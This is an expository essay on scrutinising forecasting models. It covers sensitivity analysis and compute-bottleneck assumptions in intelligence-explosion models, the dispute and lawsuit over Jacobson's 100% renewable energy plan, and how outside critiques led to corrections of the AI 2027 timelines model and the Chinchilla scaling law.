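Here E[Y|X] is the average result for a given value of X, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. In the example, Y is 1 if there is an explosion and 0 otherwise. Explosions happen in a quarter of cases, so Var(Y) is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average of Y is 0 if the returns are low and 1/2 if they are high. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, so S is 1/3. S is also 1/3 for the other condition, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

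*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applied this method to a model with a similar structure. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, the computing power needed to run AI has to fall fast enough, and AI has to take over research tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence.

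Most of the uncertainty came from how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. This rate alone accounts for 45% of the variance, and its interactions with the other five inputs account for another 31%. Those five inputs account for the remaining 24% among themselves. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest rates had an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. For a funder deciding what to measure next, this breakdown is much more useful than the 49%.

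The index also depends on how much uncertainty the modeller assigns to each input. Tadepalli's range for efficiency runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and a measurement that narrowed it would shrink the 45%. An input that the modeller holds fixed scores zero however strongly it affects the date, as α would have in the original *AI 2027* simulations.

No sensitivity analysis of Tadepalli's model can show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion, because the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli names this omission as a critical limitation. The model's elasticity of substitution scores only 2%, but it describes how well AI can substitute for people on research tasks, so the low score doesn't mean that bottlenecks in AI research hardly matter.

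### How scarce compute caps acceleration

The CES formula for research input shows how much that shortage could matter. If ρ is negative and experiment compute is fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With equal weights on labour and compute, research input therefore levels off at 2^(−1/ρ) times the original pace.

When ρ is −0.4 (an elasticity of 0.71), the ceiling is about 5.7 times the original pace. That elasticity is close to an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI used to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an explosion. When ρ is −0.1 (an elasticity of 0.91), the ceiling is 1,024 times the original pace, so raising the elasticity by 0.2 raises the ceiling about 180-fold.

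The ceilings also depend on the formula's equal weights, which a reader who varied only the elasticity would miss. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If compute gets a weight of two thirds, the ceilings fall from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 1,024 to 58.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives several reasons not to borrow the elasticity from manufacturing:

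- Economists usually estimate it from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
- The estimates cover having more workers, but not having smarter or faster ones.
- A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller scale first.
- Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments isn't really fixed.

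A sceptic can answer the last point by saying that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world can now run fewer such experiments, yet software kept improving.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which with equal weights means a ceiling of at least 32. Davidson reached this range partly by considering what researchers could do with unlimited help, judging a ceiling below 10 implausible and ruling out the values of ρ that imply one. That judgement may well be right, but a modeller who chooses ρ to fit a judgement about the ceiling can't then present a high ceiling as a finding, any more than the IIASA team could present its coal limit as one.

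### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace such judgements with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy much more compute per researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises for each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages.

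This method gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes and mean there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

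The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company can run, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. At a given scale of training, compute per researcher can change only if the number of staff changes. The −0.10 estimate therefore mostly reflects how hiring moved with relative prices, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

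The 2.58 estimate isn't robust either. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, while 2.58 does not. With equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 would be about 300.

No better estimate had appeared by September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. Modellers have chosen their own values. Kwa used an elasticity of 1, whereas the AI Futures Model treats labour and compute as slight complements. Kwa argued that the choice makes little difference up to 99% automation, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in that period. The choice matters far more after that.

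### What no change of parameters can test

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because one assumes that researchers need compute in general and the other assumes that they need large experiments in particular. Choices like this are built into a model's structure, so a user won't find them even by moving every slider.

Such a choice can greatly change r, the returns to software research. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models from the number of published papers and got a central value of 1.89, well above the threshold for acceleration in the simplest model. They then kept the same data on papers and software but added experiment compute as a necessary input, using a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute has the two-thirds share. If compute stays fixed, only the third of research input that comes from labour can grow, so the effective value of r drops to 0.63 and progress slows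 down.

They also point out that the simplest model has no limit on how much research can happen at the same time. With enough AI researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Fixing this flaw requires changing the equation rather than the value of r.

Very different equations can fit past data equally well, so a good fit isn't enough to choose between their forecasts. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 time horizons. Both have three parameters and grow faster than exponentially, and they fit the data almost equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that people can draw many different lines through these data.

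In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the two fits are identical. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T the compute used for training and C the capability of the resulting AI. Most models assume

C = A × T

But suppose that better algorithms only help if the training run is large enough to make use of them:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 under both equations. If A then rises to 1,000 while T stays at 100, the first equation gives 100,000 and the second still gives 10,000. Data from years when training compute stayed ahead of algorithms fit both equations equally well, however precise the measurements. The equations differ only when algorithms improve much faster than compute, as they do in a software-driven takeoff.

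To test a structural assumption, a critic has to write down an alternative equation, find conditions where the two give different predictions, and look for evidence from those conditions. It also helps to list what each model leaves out. In the AI Futures Model, AI with better research judgement than any human drives the fastest takeoffs. Neither Kwa's model nor Tadepalli's can produce an explosion driven by such AI, so their results are not evidence against one.

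Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to create the missing conditions for the compute bottleneck. A company could randomize researchers' compute budgets, as Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, and test whether algorithms developed on small training runs still work on large ones. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which very few organizations can afford.

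## Assumption or error: the dispute over 100% renewable energy

A number in a model can look impossible because the modellers made a mistake, or because they assumed something that readers don't know about. In 2017, a group of 21 energy researchers found such a number in a plan to run the United States entirely on renewable energy, and called it an error. The plan's lead author, the Stanford engineer Mark Jacobson, said it reflected a deliberate assumption and sued over the criticism.

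### How the model met demand

*Low-cost solution to the grid reliability problem* (Jacobson, Delucchi and colleagues, 2015) claimed that wind, water and sunlight could supply all the energy used in the 48 contiguous US states by the early 2050s, including for transport, heating and industry. The plan uses no gas, biofuels, nuclear power or stationary batteries. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper and later gave it an award.

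Their model, LOADMATCH, compares supply with demand every 30 seconds for six simulated years, using wind and sunshine data from a separate weather model. When supply exceeds demand, LOADMATCH fills most kinds of storage, then makes hydrogen, then stores heat underground for use in buildings. When supply falls short, it first postpones flexible uses of energy, such as some industrial processes, for up to eight hours. Uses that can't wait draw on stored electricity and, as a last resort, on hydropower.

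Supply met demand in the main run and in every variation, at an average cost of 11.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Jacobson and colleagues put the business cost of electricity alone at about 10.6 cents, the same as for a conventional grid. The plan's advantage came from avoiding another 17 cents in damage to health and the climate.

Hydropower supplies less than 3% of the energy in the model. But because the model uses it last, hydropower has to cover the worst shortfalls, when its output reaches about 1,300 gigawatts. In 2015, all the hydroelectric plants in the United States could produce about 101 gigawatts.

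### Why power and energy differ

Power is the rate at which a plant delivers energy. A dam's turbines limit its power, while rain and snow limit how much energy it can deliver in a year.

Over the six simulated years, or 52,548 hours, hydropower delivered 2,413 terawatt-hours, which is 2,413,000 gigawatt-hours.

average power = 2,413,000 / 52,548 = 46 gigawatts

time at 1,300 gigawatts = 2,413,000 / 1,300 = 1,856 hours

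The dams could therefore run at 1,300 gigawatts for about 13 days a year if they stood idle the rest of the time. A fixed amount of water can supply a peak that high if the dams have enough turbines.

The 2015 paper gave little sign that the plan involved adding turbines. It reports a capacity factor of 52.5% for hydropower, meaning that average output was 52.5% of the maximum. An average output of 46 gigawatts therefore implies about 87 gigawatts of turbines. With 1,300 gigawatts of turbines, the capacity factor would be 3.5%. A reader who did this division would have concluded that the plan relied on roughly the turbines that already exist.

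### The critique

Clack, Qvist and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a proposal for reliable low-cost grid power*, accepted that the United States could cut carbon emissions from electricity by 80% at reasonable cost, and that a fully renewable system was possible with unlimited resources. They disputed the claim that such a system would be cheap and reliable, and thought that keeping options such as nuclear power and carbon capture would cost less.

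The critics said the paper contained two modelling errors. They calculated from its appendix that hydropower could not exceed about 145 gigawatts, but one of its graphs showed nine times as much. They also calculated that flexible demand could not exceed 1,064 gigawatts, but another graph showed 1,944. They argued that these errors alone invalidated the study.

The critics called the tools invalid because of what LOADMATCH leaves out. It adds up all the supply, demand and storage in the country as if they were in one place, so it can't show whether power lines could carry the electricity to where people need it. It also has no reserves for breakdowns and doesn't check whether the grid could hold a steady frequency. The critics also said that nobody had adequately tested the weather model.

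Their list of implausible assumptions was longer. The plan needs 514.6 terawatt-hours of underground heat storage, about 125,000 times the capacity of the largest existing facility. The country would have to build power plants at more than 14 times its average historical rate per person, and sustain that rate. Investors would have to accept a return of around 3 to 4.5% a year, while most studies assume 6 to 9%. Clack and colleagues thought that a more realistic cost of capital could double the price of electricity.

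### Which charges the reply answers

In the same issue, PNAS published a reply in which Jacobson and colleagues called all the error claims "demonstrably false". On hydropower, they said they had meant to add turbines to existing dams while holding annual energy constant, and pointed to a footnote in an appendix table. About two weeks later, Jacobson (2017) conceded more in *Note to National Review*, writing that "our only mistakes" were failing to make this assumption clear and leaving out the cost of the turbines, which he put at about 3% of the total.

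The numbers support his claim that the assumption was intentional. In July 2017 he told Clack that hydropower's output peaked at about 1,370 gigawatts and added up to the 2,413 terawatt-hours in the published paper. If the program had failed to keep track of the available water, the totals would probably not have matched. He had also explained the assumption to Clack in writing in February 2016, 16 months before the critique came out, and was understandably annoyed that the critics still wrote as if they knew of no explanation.

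The dispute was partly about the word "error", which Jacobson took to mean a bug in the program. Clack (2020) said that the critics had never alleged a bug and that "modeling errors" meant something different. The critics had found a real contradiction between the capacity stated in Jacobson's paper and the paper's graph, but it came from an assumption that the paper did not explain.

The plan is still viable with the omitted cost included. At the paper's own discount rate and lifetime for hydropower, 3% of the total cost would pay for the added turbines at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt. At four times that cost, energy would cost about 12.7 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 11.4.

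It is much less clear that dams could work this way. At 1,300 gigawatts, they would release water about 13 times as fast as today's turbines can at full power. Clack and colleagues doubted that existing dams had room for the extra turbines and tunnels, and pointed out that environmental rules limit how dams operate. Jacobson agreed that the legitimate question was how high the discharge rate could feasibly go by 2050, but holding annual energy constant does not answer that question.

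He also argued that the plan did not need the extra turbines, because batteries or solar thermal plants with larger generators could cover the same shortfalls. A new run for the United States and Canada, without added hydropower, also gave low costs. This is good reason to think the conclusion might survive, but the run models a different system, and critics would have to examine its assumptions separately.

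Jacobson was right about flexible demand. The critics had multiplied total demand of 1,573 gigawatts by the 67.66% of it that is flexible, and treated the result as a maximum. Jacobson (2020) insisted in *On the False Statement by Dr. Ken Caldeira, under Penalty of Perjury* that the 1,573 was an average. The 2015 paper confirms this, reporting that the system delivered 82,695 terawatt-hours over 52,548 hours, an average of 1,574 gigawatts. The critics' result was therefore also an average, which flexible demand can exceed at its peak. Ken Caldeira, one of the critique's authors, nevertheless declared in 2020 that they had used the table's maximums correctly. The critics had a better point about cost, since a factory that squeezes postponed work into a few hours needs more machines. But the 2015 paper also reports that the system was reliable even with no flexible demand.

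Jacobson's answers to the remaining charges are mixed:

- **Underground heat storage.** He replied that it costs less than 1/300 as much as batteries per unit of energy, and that 60% of Denmark's heat already comes from district heating. The 2015 plan copied a working system in a Canadian community. This shows that the technology works, but not that nearly every American community could have it by 2050.
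- **Land for wind farms.** The critics estimated that the turbines would need about 6% of the land in the contiguous states. Jacobson answered with measurements from 12 wind farms in Europe and Australia, which implied less than a third of that area. He also noted that 31% of the turbines would be at sea. This is the sort of evidence that can move a dispute forward.
- **Cost of capital.** Over 30 years, raising the rate from 3% to 6% increases annual capital costs by 42%, and raising it to 9% increases them by 91%. Costs could therefore nearly double, but only at the top of the critics' range. A low rate is defensible for a study of costs to society as a whole, though a private company could not expect to build at that price.
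- **Missing grid physics.** The 2015 paper disclosed that it did not model individual power lines, and it included an average cost for long-distance transmission. That is a fair simplification in a rough cost estimate. It isn't enough to support the paper's claim that the system would exceed the electricity industry's standards for reliability.

### The lawsuit

Jacobson had tried to stop PNAS from publishing the critique. In September 2017 he sued the journal's publisher, the National Academy of Sciences, for defamation, along with Clack, the only one of the critique's 21 authors he named. He asked for a retraction and more than $10 million from each. Two weeks after suing, he sent PNAS a correction because the original description of the hydropower assumption "was not clear" (Deahl 2024, the appeal court's opinion in *Jacobson v. Clack*).

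The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case under a District of Columbia law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. At a hearing in February 2018, the trial judge said "criticizing ideas is not defamation". Jacobson withdrew the suit two days later. In an interview with Retraction Watch, *Prof who just dropped $10M suit against PNAS* (2018), he said he had offered to drop it earlier if the other side printed a correction.

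Jacobson could still be made to pay after withdrawing his lawsuit, because the law lets defendants recover their legal costs. The trial judge ruled in 2020 that he had to pay, and later set the amounts at $428,723 for the Academy and $75,000 for Clack. Jacobson argued that nobody had won, because he had dropped the case. The appeal court disagreed in February 2024, upheld both awards and told the trial court to consider adding the cost of defending them. Jacobson then petitioned for a rehearing by the full court. In June 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's *Jacobson v. Clack* page listed no ruling after the February 2024 decision.

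He has also tried to recover his costs from Stanford, his employer. In *Comments from Mark Jacobson on anti-SLAPP case*, Jacobson (2022) writes that California's Labor Commissioner ordered Stanford to pay him $69,554 because the lawsuit was a necessary expense of his job. Stanford appealed. Jacobson (2024) expected a trial in May 2024 that would also consider whether Stanford had to cover the awards to Clack and the Academy.

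No court decided who was right about the energy system. Deahl wrote, "For all we know Jacobson has the better of the scientific debate", and left that debate to scientists. Jacobson objected that whether a table contains averages is a question of fact. The division above supports him on this, but a critic can get a fact wrong without defaming anyone.

The suit probably made the dispute harder to resolve, because each side in court had a strong reason not to concede anything, even about a table. Lawyers for Clack and the Academy spent roughly a thousand hours on the case, and few academics would risk a legal bill of that size for a six-page critique. The ruling on fees gives critics in the District of Columbia some protection, but Clack waited more than six years for it.

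### The second exchange and later models

A broader argument began the same year, when Benjamin Heard and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of fully renewable electricity systems in *Burden of proof* (2017). They scored each study on whether it used mainstream demand forecasts, matched supply to demand over short intervals and in extreme weather, worked out what transmission was needed, and accounted for the services that keep a grid stable. No study scored more than four out of seven.

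Tom Brown and colleagues replied in 2018 that these requirements were important, but engineers already knew how to meet them at low cost. On this view, a study that omits grid stability is incomplete, but its main conclusion can still be right. Both sides could agree on what a model omitted and still disagree about who had to show that the omission mattered. In such a dispute, a cost estimate for the missing part is more useful than a score.

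Later modelling gives some support to Clack's side on cost and to the other side on feasibility. *Effects of Deep Reductions in Energy Storage Costs* (2020) describes a study of nearly 1,000 cases in New England and Texas, in which electricity was cheaper if the system included low-carbon plants that could run on demand. Halving the cost of storage was not enough to make a carbon-free system affordable without them. *Robust capital cost optimization of generation and multitimescale storage requirements* (2024), which models a fully renewable Australian grid, reports that recent research has answered many of the earlier objections to feasibility and that near-zero emissions are achievable according to most studies.

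Doubts about storage have lasted longer. According to the *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment Chapter 06* (2024), thermal, hydrogen and other long-duration storage were still not commercially available at the scale a reliable, fully renewable grid would need.

### Four problems with different remedies

The hydropower dispute went badly partly because people used the word "error" for several different problems.

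| Problem | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The program does something its modellers did not intend | Fix the program, rerun it and publish what changed |
| Undisclosed assumption | The program does what the modellers intended, but they never told readers | Publish a correction that states the assumption and how much the result depends on it |
| Disclosed but obscure assumption | The information is in a footnote, an appendix or the code, where most readers will miss it | Move it next to the result that depends on it |
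| Implausible assumption | Readers can see the assumption, but the evidence is against it | Provide better evidence, or rerun the model with a plausible value |

Outsiders often can't tell a coding error from an undisclosed assumption, because both produce output that the documentation doesn't explain. To find out which it is, they need to ask the modellers or read the code, as they can with open-source energy models. The cheap coal plants that Keepin found in IIASA's input file could have been either.

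An assumption can also be both obscure and implausible, and clarifying it doesn't make it plausible. The assumption of 1,300 gigawatts of hydropower was at best disclosed but obscure, and close to undisclosed given the capacity factor that Jacobson and colleagues published. The correction made the assumption clear, but dams still had to release water 13 times as fast. In AI forecasting, the 10% rule behind *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve was also disclosed, but readers still had to ask what evidence supported the 10%.

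A critic who finds a strange number should therefore ask the modellers about it first and publish their answer. Clack had Jacobson's explanation more than a year before the critique appeared. If the critics had reported that explanation and then argued that dams can't release water that fast, Jacobson would have had to defend his assumption about the dams rather than his honesty.

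## How outside critiques changed AI forecasting models

Before publishing a critique of *AI 2027*'s timelines model in June 2025, titotal sent it to Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, who checked it for factual errors. Jacobson had sued over criticism of his energy plan, but the AI Futures Project had advertised a bounty for finding faults in its forecast, and it paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Their corrections moved one of the model's median dates by more than two years, but the group kept its most disputed assumption.

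### What the critics found

The model had two versions. The simpler one extended METR's time horizon trend to the point where AI would be a superhuman coder. The other, which the forecasters preferred, estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

The program had only about 300 lines, so titotal could compare it with the written method. The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80% chance that AI would reach the target score between early 2026 and early 2027. But the code never used the curve. It used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves, which ran from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Nikola Jurkovic. Lifland said the curve had "informed" these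 ranges and agreed to make that clear. titotal at first called the omission a falsehood, then found the ranges in a table, apologized, and maintained only that the write-up gave the wrong impression.

The more consequential problem was in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland's central estimates were a speed-up of 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 at the end. If p is the share of the necessary progress that AI has made, the code calculated

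speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^p

titotal ran the simulation backwards and found that AI research in 2022 would have gone at only about 0.6 times the normal speed. A value below 1 makes no sense here, because researchers with no useful AI tools simply work at normal speed. It also contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster.

Lifland then realized that the code did not do what he had intended. The formula should have applied to the speed-up minus 1, the part that AI adds:

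speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^p

| Share of the way to a superhuman coder | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (in the past) | 0.4 | 1.01 |
| 0% (early 2025) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two formulas give the same values at both ends, so a reader who checked the inputs against the write-up would have found nothing wrong. Between those ends, the published code greatly overestimated how much AI would help. Unlike Jacobson's hydropower assumption, this was a coding error.

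Johnson's main complaint was that the forecast barely changed with the length of task AI could currently do, because so many runs used a curve that reaches infinity on a nearly fixed date. Lifland first replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 differed greatly. He later agreed that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting task length was very short.

Johnson also suspected double counting. The group had cited the recent acceleration in METR's trend as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but the model separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the same acceleration. Lifland regarded these as separate effects. By December 2025, the group agreed that the recent acceleration was weak evidence for superexponential growth and relied mainly on conceptual arguments for it.

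### A graph from outside the model

titotal also discovered that the model had not produced the graph that the group used to publicize its forecast. The caption described doublings that each got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, two of the writers of *AI 2027*, had plotted new AI systems on this graph and presented them as weak evidence for the forecast.

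The group apologized, and later found that the graph didn't match its own caption either. A bug had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier. The group pointed out that the graph showed higher time horizons in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new results would have looked even better for the forecast if plotted against the real model. That may be true, but people who used the graph to check the model's predictions were comparing results with a different curve.

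### What the modellers conceded

The group first replied in June that the critique was not strong enough to move its overall median significantly, though Lifland later added a note that it might be. The full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December. Correcting the speed-up formula alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, plus a few small ones of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures are for the simpler version of the model with Lifland's inputs.

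The group called revisions of this size normal in a young field and stressed that 30% was still a lot. A government that would prepare for a 55% chance should probably prepare for a 30% chance too. But the median moved by 27 months when people checked the work, so it wasn't precise enough to support plans for a particular year.

The group also withdrew one of its arguments for superexponential growth. It had suggested that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them, and that adjusting for this would make the trend bend further upwards. titotal showed that the adjustment more likely has the opposite effect. If companies used to hold finished models back for longer, the gap between when old and new models were ready is longer than the gap between their release dates, so progress was slower than it appears. The group also dropped the RE-Bench calculation from its next forecasting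 model.

The *Response* defended using judgement to adjust fitted curves. It also rejected the argument that 11 data points were too few for such a complicated model, because leaving out an important effect would only force the forecasters to allow for it informally. It gave backcasts limited weight because the historical data were sparse and combined three benchmarks. Fixing the speed-up formula made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The *Response* admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had tested the fit before publication.

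### Why the disputed curve gained weight

The group also said it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than its original 45%. It acknowledged that its reasoning in April 2025 had been underdeveloped. After more thought, it had become more confident in its arguments from infinite time horizons and from planning skills.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions. titotal had objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means doing a task that would take a person forever. As the group defines it, an AI has an infinite horizon if, given as much time as a person would need, it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, even if some problems remain beyond both people and AI.

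The *Response* illustrates this with a human coder who works 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for a task, the coder could make 100 attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coder can recognize a correct solution. Recognizing one might be hard for a project lasting centuries.

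The thought experiment makes an infinite horizon less strange, but it doesn't show when the trend should start to bend. titotal calculated that the curve would take AI from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could change in an AI system so quickly. The blogger Zvi gives one possible answer in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. If AI can recover from its own mistakes, errors stop building up, and an AI that can sustain a year of work has little left to learn before it can sustain two. That is plausible, but nobody can test AI on tasks that long.

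The choice of growth curve still mattered in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, switching to steady exponential growth moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034 with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged. If horizons kept doubling every four months, as they recently had, even the exponential curve gave 2030. This sensitivity is one reason the group later preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, where the shape of the curve makes less difference.

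### Whether a weak model is better than none

titotal had no objection to "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise. The objection was to presenting them as rigorous research and to people basing life decisions on them, which titotal had seen happen. A physicist would want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before relying on it. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, because precise dates would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

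The group replied that people have to rely on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays for it now and benefits over a whole career. People who ignore AI when making such decisions are in effect assuming that it will arrive late, while those who avoid long commitments are assuming that it may arrive soon. The group therefore thought that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It also found titotal's advice hard to apply without numbers. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean that AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, or that the short timelines of AI company executives deserve some weight, and those two readings would lead to very different plans.

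Zvi mostly sided with the group, arguing that titotal was holding a forecast about human institutions to the standards of physics. But Zvi accepted that even the least bad model available has to reach some minimum quality to be useful, and thought this one did.

Lifland's own forecasts partly support both sides. In April 2025, the two versions of the model gave median dates of August 2027 and December 2028 with his inputs. He nevertheless put his personal median at 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes nobody had noticed. The corrected median for the simpler version, November 2029, was close to that. His intuition was better than the model's output, as titotal might have expected. But the model had helped shape that intuition. In late 2024, he had moved his forecast for AGI from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions gave shorter timelines than he expected.

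Publishing the model also let outsiders find its mistakes, which they could not have done if the forecast had rested on a hunch. That is a good reason to publish a weak model, but not to trust it much before anyone has checked it.

### The argument over the word "bad"

titotal's title called the timelines models "bad". Zvi thought the critique was excellent and the word unnecessary, since readers would have understood that titotal disagreed strongly without it. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda defended the title. Many people read nothing else, and titotal wanted to tell a wide audience that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Zvi answered that this was a way to lower the group's status rather than to help anyone forecast better. The group, for its part, denied that the faults added up to a bad model.

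The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. Zvi replied, "This is the peer! This is the review!" One of Zvi's readers pointed out that journals review papers before publication, while most people who will ever read *AI 2027* saw it before anyone had corrected the model. The reader had a point, since almost a million people visited the group's website in the first few weeks, by its own count, and the full account of the corrections appeared eight months after the forecast. But reviewers had approved Jacobson's paper without catching its missing turbines, and journal reviewers seldom go through a program line by line, as titotal did.

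### Later dates, then earlier ones

With median inputs and superexponential growth, the disputed model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the AI Futures Model that replaced it in December 2025 forecast one in December 2031. The earlier date still reflects the mistakes, so the five-year difference overlaps with the 27-month correction, and adding the two would count some of the change twice.

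*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to giving AI a smaller effect on research before it automates coding. In the old model, the modellers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. They had also overstated the benefit of early AI tools, partly because of the faulty formula. Another year came from counting the chips needed for experiments, which Johnson had criticized the old model for leaving out. A further year came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff. The last year came from revised parameters, including 0.6 years from new data showing that time horizons had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied.

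The April 2026 revision, by contrast, moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, mostly because of new data. After METR updated its measurements and tested newer AI systems, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

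The table shows their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the April figures apply the group's reported shift of about 1.5 years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
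| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed a more cautious estimate to the original project. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the forecasters as drifting towards the company's position during 2025 and then moving abruptly back. The medians did reverse, but the two shifts had different causes. By April 2026, new data had returned Lifland to his original doubling time of 4.5 months, but his forecast did not return to the old model's 2027 because the repairs to the model still applied.

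### Two corrections from elsewhere

Forecasters of AI progress also rely on results from AI research, which can contain errors of their own. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a scaling law alongside a language model called Chinchilla. It estimates how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. One of their three methods fitted the equation

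loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the model's size, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to estimate.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate this fit without access to the data. They reconstructed the data from a published graph, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The published constants fitted these points poorly. The constants also implied that training text should grow faster than model size, whereas the original team's other two methods implied that the two should grow at about the same rate. The stated uncertainty ranges were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

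The new constants agreed with the other two methods. The original researchers then traced their bad fit to an optimization program that had stopped too early. The practical advice, to use roughly 20 words or word fragments of text for each of the model's internal weights, still held because it did not depend on the faulty fit. But anyone who had used the published constants in their own calculations had to redo that work.

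New inputs, with the same equations, also moved the median of Davidson's takeoff model from about 2040 to about 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes this to unexpectedly fast progress, but the *Response* describes it as fixing an error in some key parameters. The difference matters because a critic could have found an error in 2023, but could not have seen the unexpected progress until later. Under either explanation, the new inputs made the forecast earlier, so checking a model's inputs can support enthusiasts as well as sceptics.

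### How far the corrections travelled

| Correction | Calculation | Headline result | Public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* timelines model | Fixed, then replaced by a new model | 27 months later | Title kept, explanations added to the website |
| *AI 2027* graph | Redrawn next to real model runs | No change | Old versions had already spread |
| Chinchilla scaling law | New constants | No change | Practical advice still held |
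| Davidson's model | New inputs, same equations | About ten years earlier | Others reported the new date |

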